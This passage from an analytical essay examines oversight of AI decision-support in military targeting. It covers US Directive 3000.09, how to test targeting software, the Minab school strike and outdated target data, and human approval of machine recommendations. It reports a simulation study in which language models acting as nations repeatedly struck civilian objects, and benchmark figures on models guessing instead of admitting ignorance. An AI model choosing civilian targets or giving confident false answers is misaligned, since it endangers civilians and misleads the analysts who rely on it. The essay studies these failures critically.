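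At the development stage, these officials verify that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intends, that its design accounts for risks to non-targets, and that the program has plans for realistic tests. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. Before the weapon is fielded, the officials need demonstrated results, and the lawyers must have completed their full review. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, and engineers must be able to reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Someone must also be watching for changes in the environment, the data and how the force uses the weapon.

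Several types of weapon are exempt from the senior review. They include supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at incoming missiles and other equipment, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive covers decision-support software only in part. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which would appear to include a program that drafts target lists for an intelligence staff. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as identifying potential targets, bringing them to the operator's attention and prioritizing selected targets. If a missile battery has these functions, they must meet the directive's rules on testing, training and understandable controls. The battery would still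 be exempt from the senior review as long as the operator keeps control over the choice of target.

Maven may not count as part of a weapon system under the Pentagon's dictionary. The definition includes related equipment, so a lawyer could argue that it covers Maven, but it refers to equipment the weapon needs in order to function, and an aircraft can drop a bomb on coordinates from any source. Oddly, this means the Pentagon must test a missile's own target recognition under the directive, but perhaps not the program that determined where to send the missile.

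The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons also depends on who selects the target. The directive defines selection as identifying a target for engagement. If software identifies the targets and an officer approves each one, the records will still show a human selection. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, reports that some weapons the Pentagon has fielded as semi-autonomous could run autonomously. Outsiders can seldom check how officials classify a weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not comment on reviews of particular weapons despite months of questions.

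Some of the directive's 2023 requirements may no longer apply as of December 2026. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum that orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The memorandum also directs the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements. Tan described the update as still pending in late July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a replacement. The House version of the annual defense bill also instructs the Pentagon to update the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

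The 2023 text predates the use of language models in Maven, and there are good reasons to revise it. The dispute is over what a quick revision might remove. In a letter to the defense secretary dated a week after the memorandum, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego objected to any change that shortens testing or limits human judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). Much of his argument concerns military risks. An accident could kill American or allied troops, or lead a host country to withdraw bases and overflight rights, so an enemy would have a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. According to DefenseScoop, he also asked how the new version would handle targeting recommendations from decision-support systems, which the 2023 text largely leaves out.

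### A test programme, step by step

A military force can test targeting software before relying on it, whatever the software's legal category. A hypothetical example is a program that searches satellite images for ammunition stores like the warehouse.

Testers first write down the permitted use. "Finds ammunition stores" is too vague to test. A better definition would be "identifies buildings in one province as possible ammunition stores, using daylight images less than three days old, for an analyst who has 15 minutes to check each building." The commander can also use this definition later to see which uses nobody has tested.

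Next, the testers choose representative data. The test images should come from the same sensors and region as the planned use, and the developers must not have trained the program on them. The images should include difficult cases, such as bakeries with night deliveries, farm depots, clinics, and decoys that an enemy might build. The testers also need to know what was really in each building. If they take the answers from the analysts who labelled the training data, the test will measure only whether the program agrees with those analysts.

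Suppose a program that identifies ammunition stores is tested on 10,000 buildings, of which 100 contain ammunition. It finds 90 of the 100 stores and wrongly flags 198 of the other 9,900 buildings, a false positive rate of 2%. It has classified 9,792 buildings correctly, so the manufacturer can advertise 97.9% accuracy. But an analyst receives 288 nominations, and more than two-thirds of them are wrong. Because ammunition stores are rare, even a small error rate among ordinary buildings produces more wrong nominations than correct ones. Testers therefore have to report false positives and missed targets separately, along with the share of nominations that are correct.

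They also have to break down the errors by condition. In this example, the false positives might be distributed as follows:

| Setting | Buildings without ammunition | False positives | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countryside | 7,900 | 40 | 0.5% |
| Towns | 2,000 | 158 | 7.9% |
| All | 9,900 | 198 | 2.0% |

The program's overall error rate is 2%, but it is almost sixteen times as high in towns as in the countryside, and more civilians live near a strike in a town. A commander could reasonably accept the program for rural areas but not for towns.

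Such breakdowns require many test cases. By a common rule of thumb, if testers see no errors in *n* independent cases, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. To show that the rate is under 1%, they need 300 cases without an error. To show this separately for towns and countryside, by day and by night, they need 1,200 in total, 300 for each of the four combinations. Testers may struggle to find 300 buildings with known contents in a hostile town, and if they can't, the error rate there remains unknown.

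The operators should be part of the test, because the harm depends on which nominations they accept. Checking all 288 nominations for 15 minutes each takes 72 hours of work. If analysts working at this pace reject 80% of the 198 false positives, about 40 get through. If they have two minutes for each nomination and reject only 40% of the false positives, about 119 get through, three times as many with the same program. Testers can measure how many errors the staff misses by planting known mistakes among the nominations and running the exercise at the tempo the commander expects in war.

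The test results then set limits on how the system may be used. An approval could specify the software version, sensors, region and target types it covers, exclude towns, and cap the number of nominations per analyst per day. It should also set an error rate at which the commander must stop using the program. Someone outside the development team should sign the approval, since the team has an interest in a favourable result.

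After each update, testers run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the individual errors as well as the totals, because a new version might find five more stores but also begin to flag clinics. They also need some new cases every time, because developers who see the test set repeatedly will tune the program to it, and because the enemy changes its habits. For weapons, the Department of Defense requires any later change to be tested to check that critical safety features have not degraded. A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved.

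### When an earlier result no longer applies

A change of theatre can undermine a test result even if the software's error rates stay the same. Suppose the force moves the imaginary program to a province where only 20 of 10,000 buildings hold ammunition. The program still finds 90% of the stores and wrongly flags 2% of the other buildings, so it produces 18 correct nominations and about 200 false ones. About one nomination in twelve is correct, compared with almost one in three in the original province. An analyst who learned to trust the program there will trust it too much in the new province.

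Error rates usually change as well. Public accuracy figures for real targeting systems are scarce, but some show this. In Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), Katrina Manson reported that soldiers of the American 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. These figures are more than two years old and may not reflect Maven's accuracy today, but they show why a commander in a northern winter should not rely on a result from a desert exercise. The 90% accuracy reported for Lavender is less informative because it is not broken down by condition and depends on how the checkers defined membership of an armed group.

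A change in the data can do even more damage. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Patrick Tucker, Defense One, 2021) describes an American case. Developers had trained an experimental program on images from one sensor, which showed a single missile from an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it images from another sensor, which showed several missiles from almost directly above. According to Major General Daniel Simpson, the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, although its confidence score was about 90%. A score like this would have misled an officer who had no other information.

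A force also needs new tests when it replaces a language model. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured how much the choice of model can matter, using 90 simulated crises in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acting as the opposing nations over several turns. The study counted how often the models chose civilian or dual-use targets and scored the civilian casualties their choices would cause.

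All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, almost four times Gemini 2.5's average of 0.90. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The average casualty score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a short test would have made the models look more restrained than they were.

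Drinkall's experiment is limited because it used public models without military adaptation and had them act for whole nations, whereas a decision-support system advises a staff that includes a lawyer. Drinkall does not claim to predict how adapted military systems would behave. The models are also old as of December 2026, so the rates he found should not be applied to their successors.

More recent tests cover current models, but they instead measure how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. On the rest of those questions, the models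 mostly admitted that they did not know.

These were general knowledge questions, so the percentages are not error rates in targeting. But a model's tendency to give false answers when it doesn't know matters to an analyst who wants to know what a building is for. If the same rates held for 100 buildings that a model could not identify correctly, one model would give a false answer for 59 of them and another for 4. Analysts used to the cautious model would have learned to trust most of its answers, and could be badly misled after a switch. Even two models from the same company differed by a factor of almost three. The Pentagon has already changed its suppliers of language models since it barred Anthropic, and testing Claude in Maven would not have shown how a replacement behaves.

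### Whether American programs have to do this

The United States has usable guidance on testing AI but is weaker on the other controls. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* traced two imaginary programs through the planning phase of the Pentagon's standard process for buying software. One program combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets. The other plans fuel-efficient flights and contains no machine learning. The flight planner served as a comparison, because a gap that affected only the targeting program probably came from AI rather than from generally loose rules.

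An analyst then judged whether official guidance was explicit, partial or absent on five problems: data, testing, cybersecurity and traceability, maintenance after delivery, and human oversight. For the targeting program, guidance on testing was explicit if the program office also used supplementary documents from the Pentagon's AI office. Guidance on the other four problems was partial.

The acquisition route only partly covered human oversight because it requires no document dedicated to it, such as an oversight plan. This hardly matters for the flight-planning software, whose users can check a route against the fuel and the weather. It matters more for a targeting program, because the person supervising it has to notice when it is working outside the conditions in which it was tested, and the developer has to plan for that before writing the software.

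The guidance is also vague about when to test again. It sets no standard threshold at which declining performance requires retraining or a new approval, so a program office might treat a new model as a routine software update. It does not clearly require a record linking each release to its data, model and settings. Without one, investigators might be unable to tell whether a bad nomination came from faulty code, corrupted training data or a compromised model. The study proposes a special track for AI programs, with a required annex on training data and written conditions for retraining, withdrawing or re-approving a system.

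These findings concern documents, not actual programs. A single analyst made all the judgements, and the scenarios were invented. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, provides some evidence of what offices actually do. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the GAO's October survey of officials from 10 military AI projects, some of which identify targets.

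Most of the ten projects sampled, out of more than 300, had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The staffing figures are stronger evidence of a problem. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten positions for the division that helps projects follow the tenets, and by February 2026 it had filled three.

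Independent testers are stretched too. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports on another GAO audit, which found that the Pentagon's operational test office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track route for new weapons. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand this oversight. Most of these programs are not AI targeting tools, but the same office sets the standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons.

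Rapid fielding and thorough testing of military AI conflict less than Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's argument suggests. He has argued that moving too slowly is more dangerous than fielding imperfectly aligned systems. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development, and it made 13 recommendations to the Pentagon, partly to encourage this practice. A force could run every new version of its targeting software through a library of test cases overnight. Trials with operators would take longer, but the force could keep using the version it had already approved until they were complete.

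## Verifying targets and the data behind them

Tests measure how often a system is wrong on average, but before each attack someone still has to check whether the particular building or person is a lawful target. A program that passed every test can nominate the wrong building if it relies on a record ten years out of date. The duty to verify targets, one of the precautions in Article 57, addresses that risk.

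### What "feasible" means when the attacker sets the pace

Attackers must do everything "feasible" to verify targets, meaning everything practically possible given both humanitarian and military needs. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) treats a check as feasible, and therefore compulsory, when the civilians it would save outweigh the burden on the attacker in time, staff, danger to its own troops or missed targets. A heavy burden can't excuse an attack that falls below the minimum standard of distinction.

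The result depends on how often the system is wrong. A check that halves the number of false positives would prevent 100 mistakes in every 1,000 nominations if 20% of nominations are wrong, but only five if 1% are wrong. The same check could be compulsory for the first system and optional for the second, so a force that has not measured its system's error rate doesn't know what the law requires of it. Wolf therefore puts measuring that rate first among the precautions for choosing how a system recognises targets.

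Time pressure is harder to assess. Unlike a platoon under fire, an air force that opens a war can choose the date. As the first section described, Human Rights Watch argues that a force that does so cannot use lack of time as an excuse. The best reply is that speed is itself a military advantage, because an opening wave depends on surprise and launchers that survive the first night will have moved by the second.

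A commander may see the delay for verification as a drawback, but it affects only particular targets. A mobile launcher may be gone tomorrow, while a building on a naval base will still be there. The commander can strike the verified targets on the first day and leave the building until somebody has looked at a recent photograph of it.

AI also changes which checks are feasible. If software can compare old and new satellite images of a site in seconds, a force that owns the software will struggle to argue that the check was not feasible. Under Wolf's test, buying faster tools can therefore add to the checks that the law requires.

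### Errors and checks at three stages

Wolf divides the use of a decision-support system into stages. The main ones are legal qualification, classification, and identification and location. Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage, because careful work at one does not protect civilians from careless work at another. For example, a staff might establish beyond doubt that a factory is military, and then order pilots to bomb from so high that they hit a similar factory next to it.

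Legal qualification means deciding who or what may be attacked. A staff can do this for one object, such as a bridge, or for a whole class, such as the active members of an armed group. The possible error at this stage is legal, such as classing the civil servants of a movement with an armed wing as lawful targets. Wolf finds little sign that states use AI for this decision, so lawyers still check the definition before anyone searches for people who fit it. Software makes this check more important because it applies one definition to an entire population.

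Classification means deciding which people or objects belong to the class. Sometimes a system can look for the fact that makes someone a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group. More often it looks for a proxy, a feature that tends to accompany that fact. A uniform is an old and usually reliable proxy for membership in the enemy's forces, which is what makes soldiers lawful targets.

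Fighters who wear no uniform can be identified only by weaker signs. Wolf cites media reports that mention being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Families who have fled bombing also change their phones and addresses, so none of these signs means much alone. A system combines many of them into a score. In Wolf's illustration, a person who shows all ten signs has a 90% probability of belonging to the armed group, and the figure falls to 80% for some combinations of nine and to 70% for eight.

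A strict threshold for identifying fighters protects civilians but misses fighters. Wolf imagines a system in which 99% of the people who show every sign of being a fighter are fighters, but only half of all fighters show every sign. If the commander accepts people who show 90% of the signs, the system finds more fighters but also marks more civilians as fighters. Wolf argues that the commander must quantify both effects before choosing a threshold.

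During classification, the force can choose proxies that produce fewer false positives. It can also go back to a slower method that relies on people if that method is more accurate, though Wolf sees no inherent reason why it should be. A reviewer can check whether a nomination looks right given some of its data, but probably cannot retrace how the system combined all the signs. Giving the reviewer evidence that the system has not used is more promising, but that evidence has to distinguish civilians from fighters. The reported check on Lavender's nominations was whether the person was male, which would have removed women from the list but left every wrongly marked man on it.

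The last step is to identify and locate the target, once the force knows whom or what it wants to attack. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners mistook it for a different building. Software can make a similar mistake with people if it tracks a phone instead of its owner, since a man who borrows his brother's phone will appear on the screen as his brother. The check is to confirm the person's identity shortly before the strike with something other than the phone, such as a live camera view of his face.

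In older procedures, staffs usually needed only one of these last two stages. A soldier who meets someone in enemy uniform classifies and locates that person at the same moment. A force that draws up a list of names and looks for them later has to get both steps right. If each step is correct 90% of the time and the errors are unrelated, the target is both lawful and present in only 81% of attacks.

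### Why a second source matters

The earlier test of a program that searched for ammunition stores showed that a small error rate can produce many wrong nominations when real targets are rare. The same is true when a system searches for people. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 people in a district are lawful targets. If a system correctly marks 90% of them (1,800 people) and wrongly marks 1% of the other 98,000 (980 people), about 35% of the 2,780 people it marks are not lawful targets.

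More than one in three people the system marks are not fighters, even though it wrongly marks only 1% of civilians. An officer who hears only the 1% figure may assume that a marked person is almost certainly a fighter. Article 50 presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. The law sets no percentage, but it is hard to see how a mark from this system could remove that doubt by itself.

Suppose the force also has informants, who know nothing about the system's results. They confirm 80% of the lawful targets on the list and wrongly confirm 5% of the civilians. If the force keeps only the people the informants confirm, the list shrinks to 1,440 lawful targets and 49 civilians.

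The improvement depends on the informants making different mistakes from the system. If the force replaced them with a second program that read the same phone records, that program might find the same 1,440 lawful targets but repeat 60% of the first program's mistakes. The list would then still contain 588 civilians:

| Evidence required | Lawful targets on the list | Civilians on the list | Civilian share |
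|---|---|---|---|
| The system alone | 1,800 | 980 | 35% |
| The system and independent informants | 1,440 | 49 | 3% |
| The system and a program using the same records | 1,440 | 588 | 29% |

The last two rows would look alike on the screen, because each nomination would carry two confirmations. A commander therefore has to ask where each source got its information. The independent check takes 931 civilians off the list, but the force also gives up 360 lawful targets. Under Wolf's comparison, only an extraordinary military loss would justify leaving those civilians on the list.

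### The Minab school strike

The most serious recent failure of verification involved a building rather than a person. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, three missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the southern province of Hormozgan. Estimates of the number of pupils present range from 170 to 264.

Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, *When Intelligence Fails*, describes three missiles. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to an interior prayer room and phoned parents to collect them. The second hit that room, and the third probably landed close by.

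The reported death toll has risen. In March, NPR's report on Michigan Public (2026) gave at least 165, and Iran's ambassador to the United Nations put it at 175 or more, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*. The latest figure, from Iranian state media, is 182 (168 children and 14 adults), which CNN repeated in a July 2026 report carried by KEYT. The Associated Press calls the strike the deadliest reported of the war.

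The school building had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them, and the school had its own entrance. Watchtowers were gone, the asphalt had a sports field painted on it, and the walls were decorated in blue and pink. Air Force Times reports that the base remained fewer than 100 yards away. The school had a website and was active on social media.

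An Iranian teachers' representative told the Associated Press that many of the pupils came from families with ties to the Guard or other state institutions (South China Morning Post, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren 4 months ago*, 2026). The base next door was a lawful target, but these ties did not make the school one, because the children of soldiers are civilians.

The public evidence points strongly to the United States as the attacker. The investigative group Bellingcat geolocated a video showing an American Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base the same day. Munitions experts told NBC News and CNN that fragments photographed after the attack were consistent with a Tomahawk, and no other country in the war is known to use them. President Trump first blamed Iran, and in late June he said he had seen nothing to make him believe the United States was responsible.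 By then, The New York Times (2026) and other outlets had reported that a preliminary military inquiry found the United States at fault.

Accounts of what happened inside the American targeting process come mainly from unnamed officials. They said that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, still labelled the building as part of the base, and that officers at Central Command used that label to prepare the coordinates for the strike. According to The New York Times, intelligence officers are expected to update old DIA data with newer material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery. The DIA had focused more on Iran's missiles, and on China and North Korea, than on Iran's navy.

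Somebody may have found the error years earlier. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst wrote a note in 2019 identifying the site as a school. The analyst's tool was not linked to the ageing target database, which the agency had fallen behind in replacing. A source told CNN that a separate surveillance tool picked up the changes at the site but the findings never reached the database. The two accounts may describe the same event.

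Three sources told CNN that alerts in the Pentagon's own target-development software warned users to recheck old intelligence. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's report, senior officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", and analysts could not update all the information before the attacks began. One source said of the mistake, "It was obviously old info."

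If this is right, the staff knew that some of its records were out of date and went ahead anyway. The sources do not establish that anyone knew about this building. Central Command did not respond when The New Arab asked about CNN's report.

Staff had their first chance to catch the error during target development, when they should have confirmed what the building was currently used for. Just Security places the likely failure at this stage. The DIA shared responsibility for verifying the target with the targeting officers, the lawyers and the approving commander at Central Command. But the lawyer would probably have worked from the same label identifying the building as naval, and a correct legal analysis based on that label could not have revealed that the building was a school.

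Reviewers should have checked the target again shortly before the attack. Former military leaders told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that reviewers look over preplanned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for it at Minab. A reviewer without an older photograph would have had little reason to ask for it, because a walled building beside a naval base looks normal to someone who expects a base.

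A 2015 Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction required imagery no more than 90 days old before a strike. If that rule or a similar one was still in force, it should also have helped. In that case, either nobody obtained a recent image or somebody examined one and failed to recognise a school, and these two faults need different remedies.

The last opportunity to stop the attack came between the missiles. The duty to suspend a mistaken attack and Article 57's requirement of constant care to spare civilians both still applied. It is not publicly known whether anyone saw the effects of the first missile before the others arrived, or whether the force had programmed all three in advance. If it had, the checks before launch would matter even more, because nobody would have planned to look again.

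After the preliminary assessment, the United States opened a formal inquiry in March under a general from outside Central Command. Investigators interviewed people who had taken part in the strike. They sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing further CNN reporting. An official said the later delay came from having to examine mistakes that went back years.

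CNN's sources also said that the military had not ordered the full DIA review that normally follows a notable strike. One source said the review could not run alongside the independent inquiry. When lawmakers demanded the findings in July, a defense official said the investigation was ongoing (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). As of late November 2026, the Pentagon had still not published the findings.

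### Whether AI was to blame

American forces relied on Maven in the campaign, but no public evidence shows that it nominated the school, raised its priority or displayed it to the officers who approved the strike. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data programs were at fault, according to The New York Times, and officials have said that this is unlikely.

One reading is that people and institutions failed in ways that long predate AI. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blame the human staff who build target lists. They describe the Minab base as a deliberate target, probably from a list the United States had compiled over decades, whereas current AI tools mainly help with unknown or moving targets. The Belgrade bombing shows that an out-of-date map can cause the same kind of disaster without AI. Lawfare also blames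 the Pentagon's practices rather than the presence of AI, and cites a mistaken strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

Albergotti goes further and says AI would probably not make this error, because a deeper look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. This is persuasive for a tool that compares images or searches the web, but it does not apply to one that ranks entries from the DIA's database, which would take in the false label along with everything else. Just Security warns that in this second case AI would not have created the error but might have "laundered it into the strike package", making an old label look like fresh analysis.

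The competing explanation is that AI made the campaign fast enough for an old error to get through. CNN's sources describe warnings that people set aside and updates that analysts did not finish, as one would expect when forces hit more than 1,000 targets in a day. A staff preparing 100 targets might have reached the Minab file in time. Albergotti rejects the idea that AI caused this strike, but he also worries that reviewers will be unable to keep up as software compiles targets faster.

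The main problem with this reading is that the wrong label went uncorrected for about ten years, even though, for nearly all of that time, nobody was in a hurry. There is also no public figure for how many of the first day's targets existed only because of AI.

The available evidence strongly supports an institutional failure. The pace of work plausibly contributed too, but AI's contribution to that pace is unknown. Both explanations could be true, since the error could have come from the database and haste could have removed the last chance to catch it. It would help to know from the Pentagon's files how many targets each reviewer had in the final 48 hours and whether Maven had drawn the school's entry from the database. If reviewers had plenty of time and worked from an older list, the explanation based on AI would be much weaker.

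### How to keep target data current

The remedies are largely the same under either interpretation, because an outdated label is dangerous whether human staff or a program relies on it.

Every entry in a target database should show when somebody last confirmed what the place was and when that confirmation expires. The interval should depend on how quickly that kind of target can change. A sighting of a mobile launcher might expire within hours, a runway might stay valid for a year, and a building in a town could follow the 90-day limit that the Joint Chiefs of Staff set for imagery.

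If CNN's sources are right, the American software already had warnings, and officials ignored them. An expired entry should therefore block approval until someone renews it. Renewal should require attaching a recent image to the file, because otherwise a hurried analyst could click through hundreds of entries. If a commander can override the block, they should have to enter a name and a reason.

The work is manageable in peacetime. Suppose a regional command has 10,000 fixed targets, renews each one every 90 days and spends 20 minutes on each renewal. That comes to about 111 renewals a day, or 37 hours of work, which five analysts on duty could handle. The work becomes unmanageable if the command leaves thousands of renewals until the week before a war. Even then, the commander can postpone the expired targets and begin with the others.

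**Automatic cross-checks.** Software can compare the coordinates of every target with no-strike lists, public maps, business directories and school websites. Albergotti cites Reuters reporting that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the Minab school. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts favour automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and having people review anything unusual. It also reports that the Pentagon has since announced an initiative on AI agents. Whether the initiative makes targeting more careful will depend on whether the Pentagon uses the agents to check old target entries or to produce new ones.

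These comparisons need to include sources outside the military's own records, since two lists drawn from the same outdated survey will share its errors. The software also has to recognise names in the local language and search the area around each point, because a map may mark a school at its gate.

Public data can be wrong too, and an enemy who knew about the check could label a barracks as a school. A match should therefore send the target back to an analyst, not permanently remove it from the list. Analysts should treat the lack of a match as very weak evidence that a target is not a school or clinic, since many are not on any map. The extra work would be modest. The reported total for the first month in Iran was 13,000 targets. If the software flagged 5% of them and an analyst spent half an hour on each flagged target, the reviews would take 325 hours, or about eight working weeks for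 one person.

The same approach would fix a weakness in the image comparison that Albergotti's sources describe. Staff requested that comparison only after a reviewer noticed an anomaly, but the software is meant to find changes that reviewers miss. A force could run it on every fixed target, comparing the newest image with the one used for the original label. At Minab, the fence, the new entrances and the sports field would all have been visible changes.

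**Resolving conflicts between sources.** An alert is useful only if someone has to act on it. If the reports about the 2019 note are correct, the American military had the correct information about the target, but the officers who prepared the strike received incorrect information. Analysts' notes should be linked to the target's entry, whatever tool the analyst used, so that the lawyer and the commander see any disagreement in the target folder.

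A named analyst should then resolve the disagreement before approval and record which evidence settled it. The analyst should not simply count sources, because five reports that copy one old label are weaker evidence than one recent photograph. The software should not average the sources into a single confidence score, because that would hide the note behind the label. If the analyst cannot resolve the disagreement and the building may be a school, the analyst should presume under Article 52 that it is not in military use.

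A strict rule of this kind would sometimes delay attacks on real military sites. Commanders need an exception for troops under fire, who can't wait for an analyst to compare two databases. That exception would not have covered Minab, where the attacker chose the day to strike a building that had stood in the same place for more than a decade.

Commanders can test whether these rules work before they approve a list. Analysts who did not build the list could choose 60 entries at random and re-examine each one with fresh imagery, which would take 20 hours at 20 minutes an entry. If they found no wrong labels, the rule of thumb from the section on testing would allow the commander to be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the labels were wrong. On a list of 1,000 targets, 5% would still be 50 places, so the sample cannot confirm that any particular unchecked building is labelled correctly.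 But if the sample contains many errors, it can show that the database is in poor condition while the commander still has time to hold back the entries that nobody has rechecked.

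## Human approval of machine recommendations

Current records and independent sources protect civilians only if the officer who approves a target uses them. Armed forces often cite this officer's approval as proof that people remain in charge. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 warned that such approval may not be enough, because AI is doing more of the work of identifying and recommending targets and people have less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

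*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for what appears to be the same hearing, mentions growing concern about "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". It lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. Most governments and armies also say they want people to stay in control, but they mean different things by "control".

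### What each standard asks of the officer

*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) explains the oldest terms, which describe where a person stands in relation to a decision "loop". An operator in the loop must authorise each use of force, either by considering a particular target or by choosing from a list. An operator on the loop supervises a system that can find and fire at targets by itself, and may have only a short time to veto an attack. If nobody is involved, the system is off the loop, which makes it an autonomous weapon. If the operator does nothing, the attack goes ahead with a human on the loop but not with a human in the loop.

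A decision-support system has a human in the loop by definition, so even an officer who approves every recommendation without reading it satisfies a rule that requires one. Bode writes that adding a person at the end of the process gives only the "nominal appearance of meaningful human control", because the rule usually takes no account of people's skills and weaknesses. Air-defence crews, for example, are formally in or on the loop but may have only seconds to decide.

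Campaigners and scholars use the phrase "meaningful human control" to rule out this kind of empty approval. At a minimum, it should require the officer to know why the system nominated the target, check that reason against evidence, and be able to say no. This is the most demanding of the standards for the individual officer, but it is hard to enforce because nobody has settled how much control is meaningful. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the debate has not reached consensus and that the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead.

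US Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define the phrase. It could require an hour's study before striking a building in a town and no individual decision before intercepting an incoming missile. That flexibility is sensible, but it leaves the military to decide how much judgment is appropriate when the military also wants to move faster.

The phrase is also only departmental policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to the congressional armed services committees that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing people without real human control. Tsotniashvili, an advocate of legislation quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), says the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such directives without Congress.

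Congress has begun to consider firmer rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a House draft of the annual defense bill would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions on the use of force, including target development.

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a separate bill introduced by three House members in July. It would subject any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The word "or" weakens this requirement considerably, because a supervisor who has only a brief chance to veto an attack still provides a form of oversight. The bill's other main requirement, that commanders verify AI-generated targets using a source that is not AI, is stricter.

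Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They write mainly about military robots and draw on Australian doctrine. In that doctrine, command combines responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is the narrower task of directing how others carry out orders. In their view, meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and a commander who micromanages them. They prefer mission command, in which a commander sets out the purpose, constraints and acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest.

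For a targeting system, that would probably move most of the commander's work earlier, to decisions such as which targets the system may look for and how much doubt is acceptable. The approving officer would then check that nominations stay within those limits. This has an advantage, because choices about data and thresholds determine much of what reaches the officer's screen. But mission command works because subordinates understand what their commander wants. A lieutenant who finds families in a warehouse will report it without being ordered to, whereas software will flag them only if someone designed it to. Hepworth and colleagues accept that several principles of mission command apply to machines in some contexts and not in others. Their standard is a useful addition to case-by-case approval but would be a poor replacement for it.

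A commander cannot tell from any of these phrases whether earlier approvals were sound. That depends on how people respond to a machine's advice, which researchers can measure.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice, for example by approving an attack on a bakery because the system nominated it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, for example by not looking for a clinic when no alert appeared. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to trust it.

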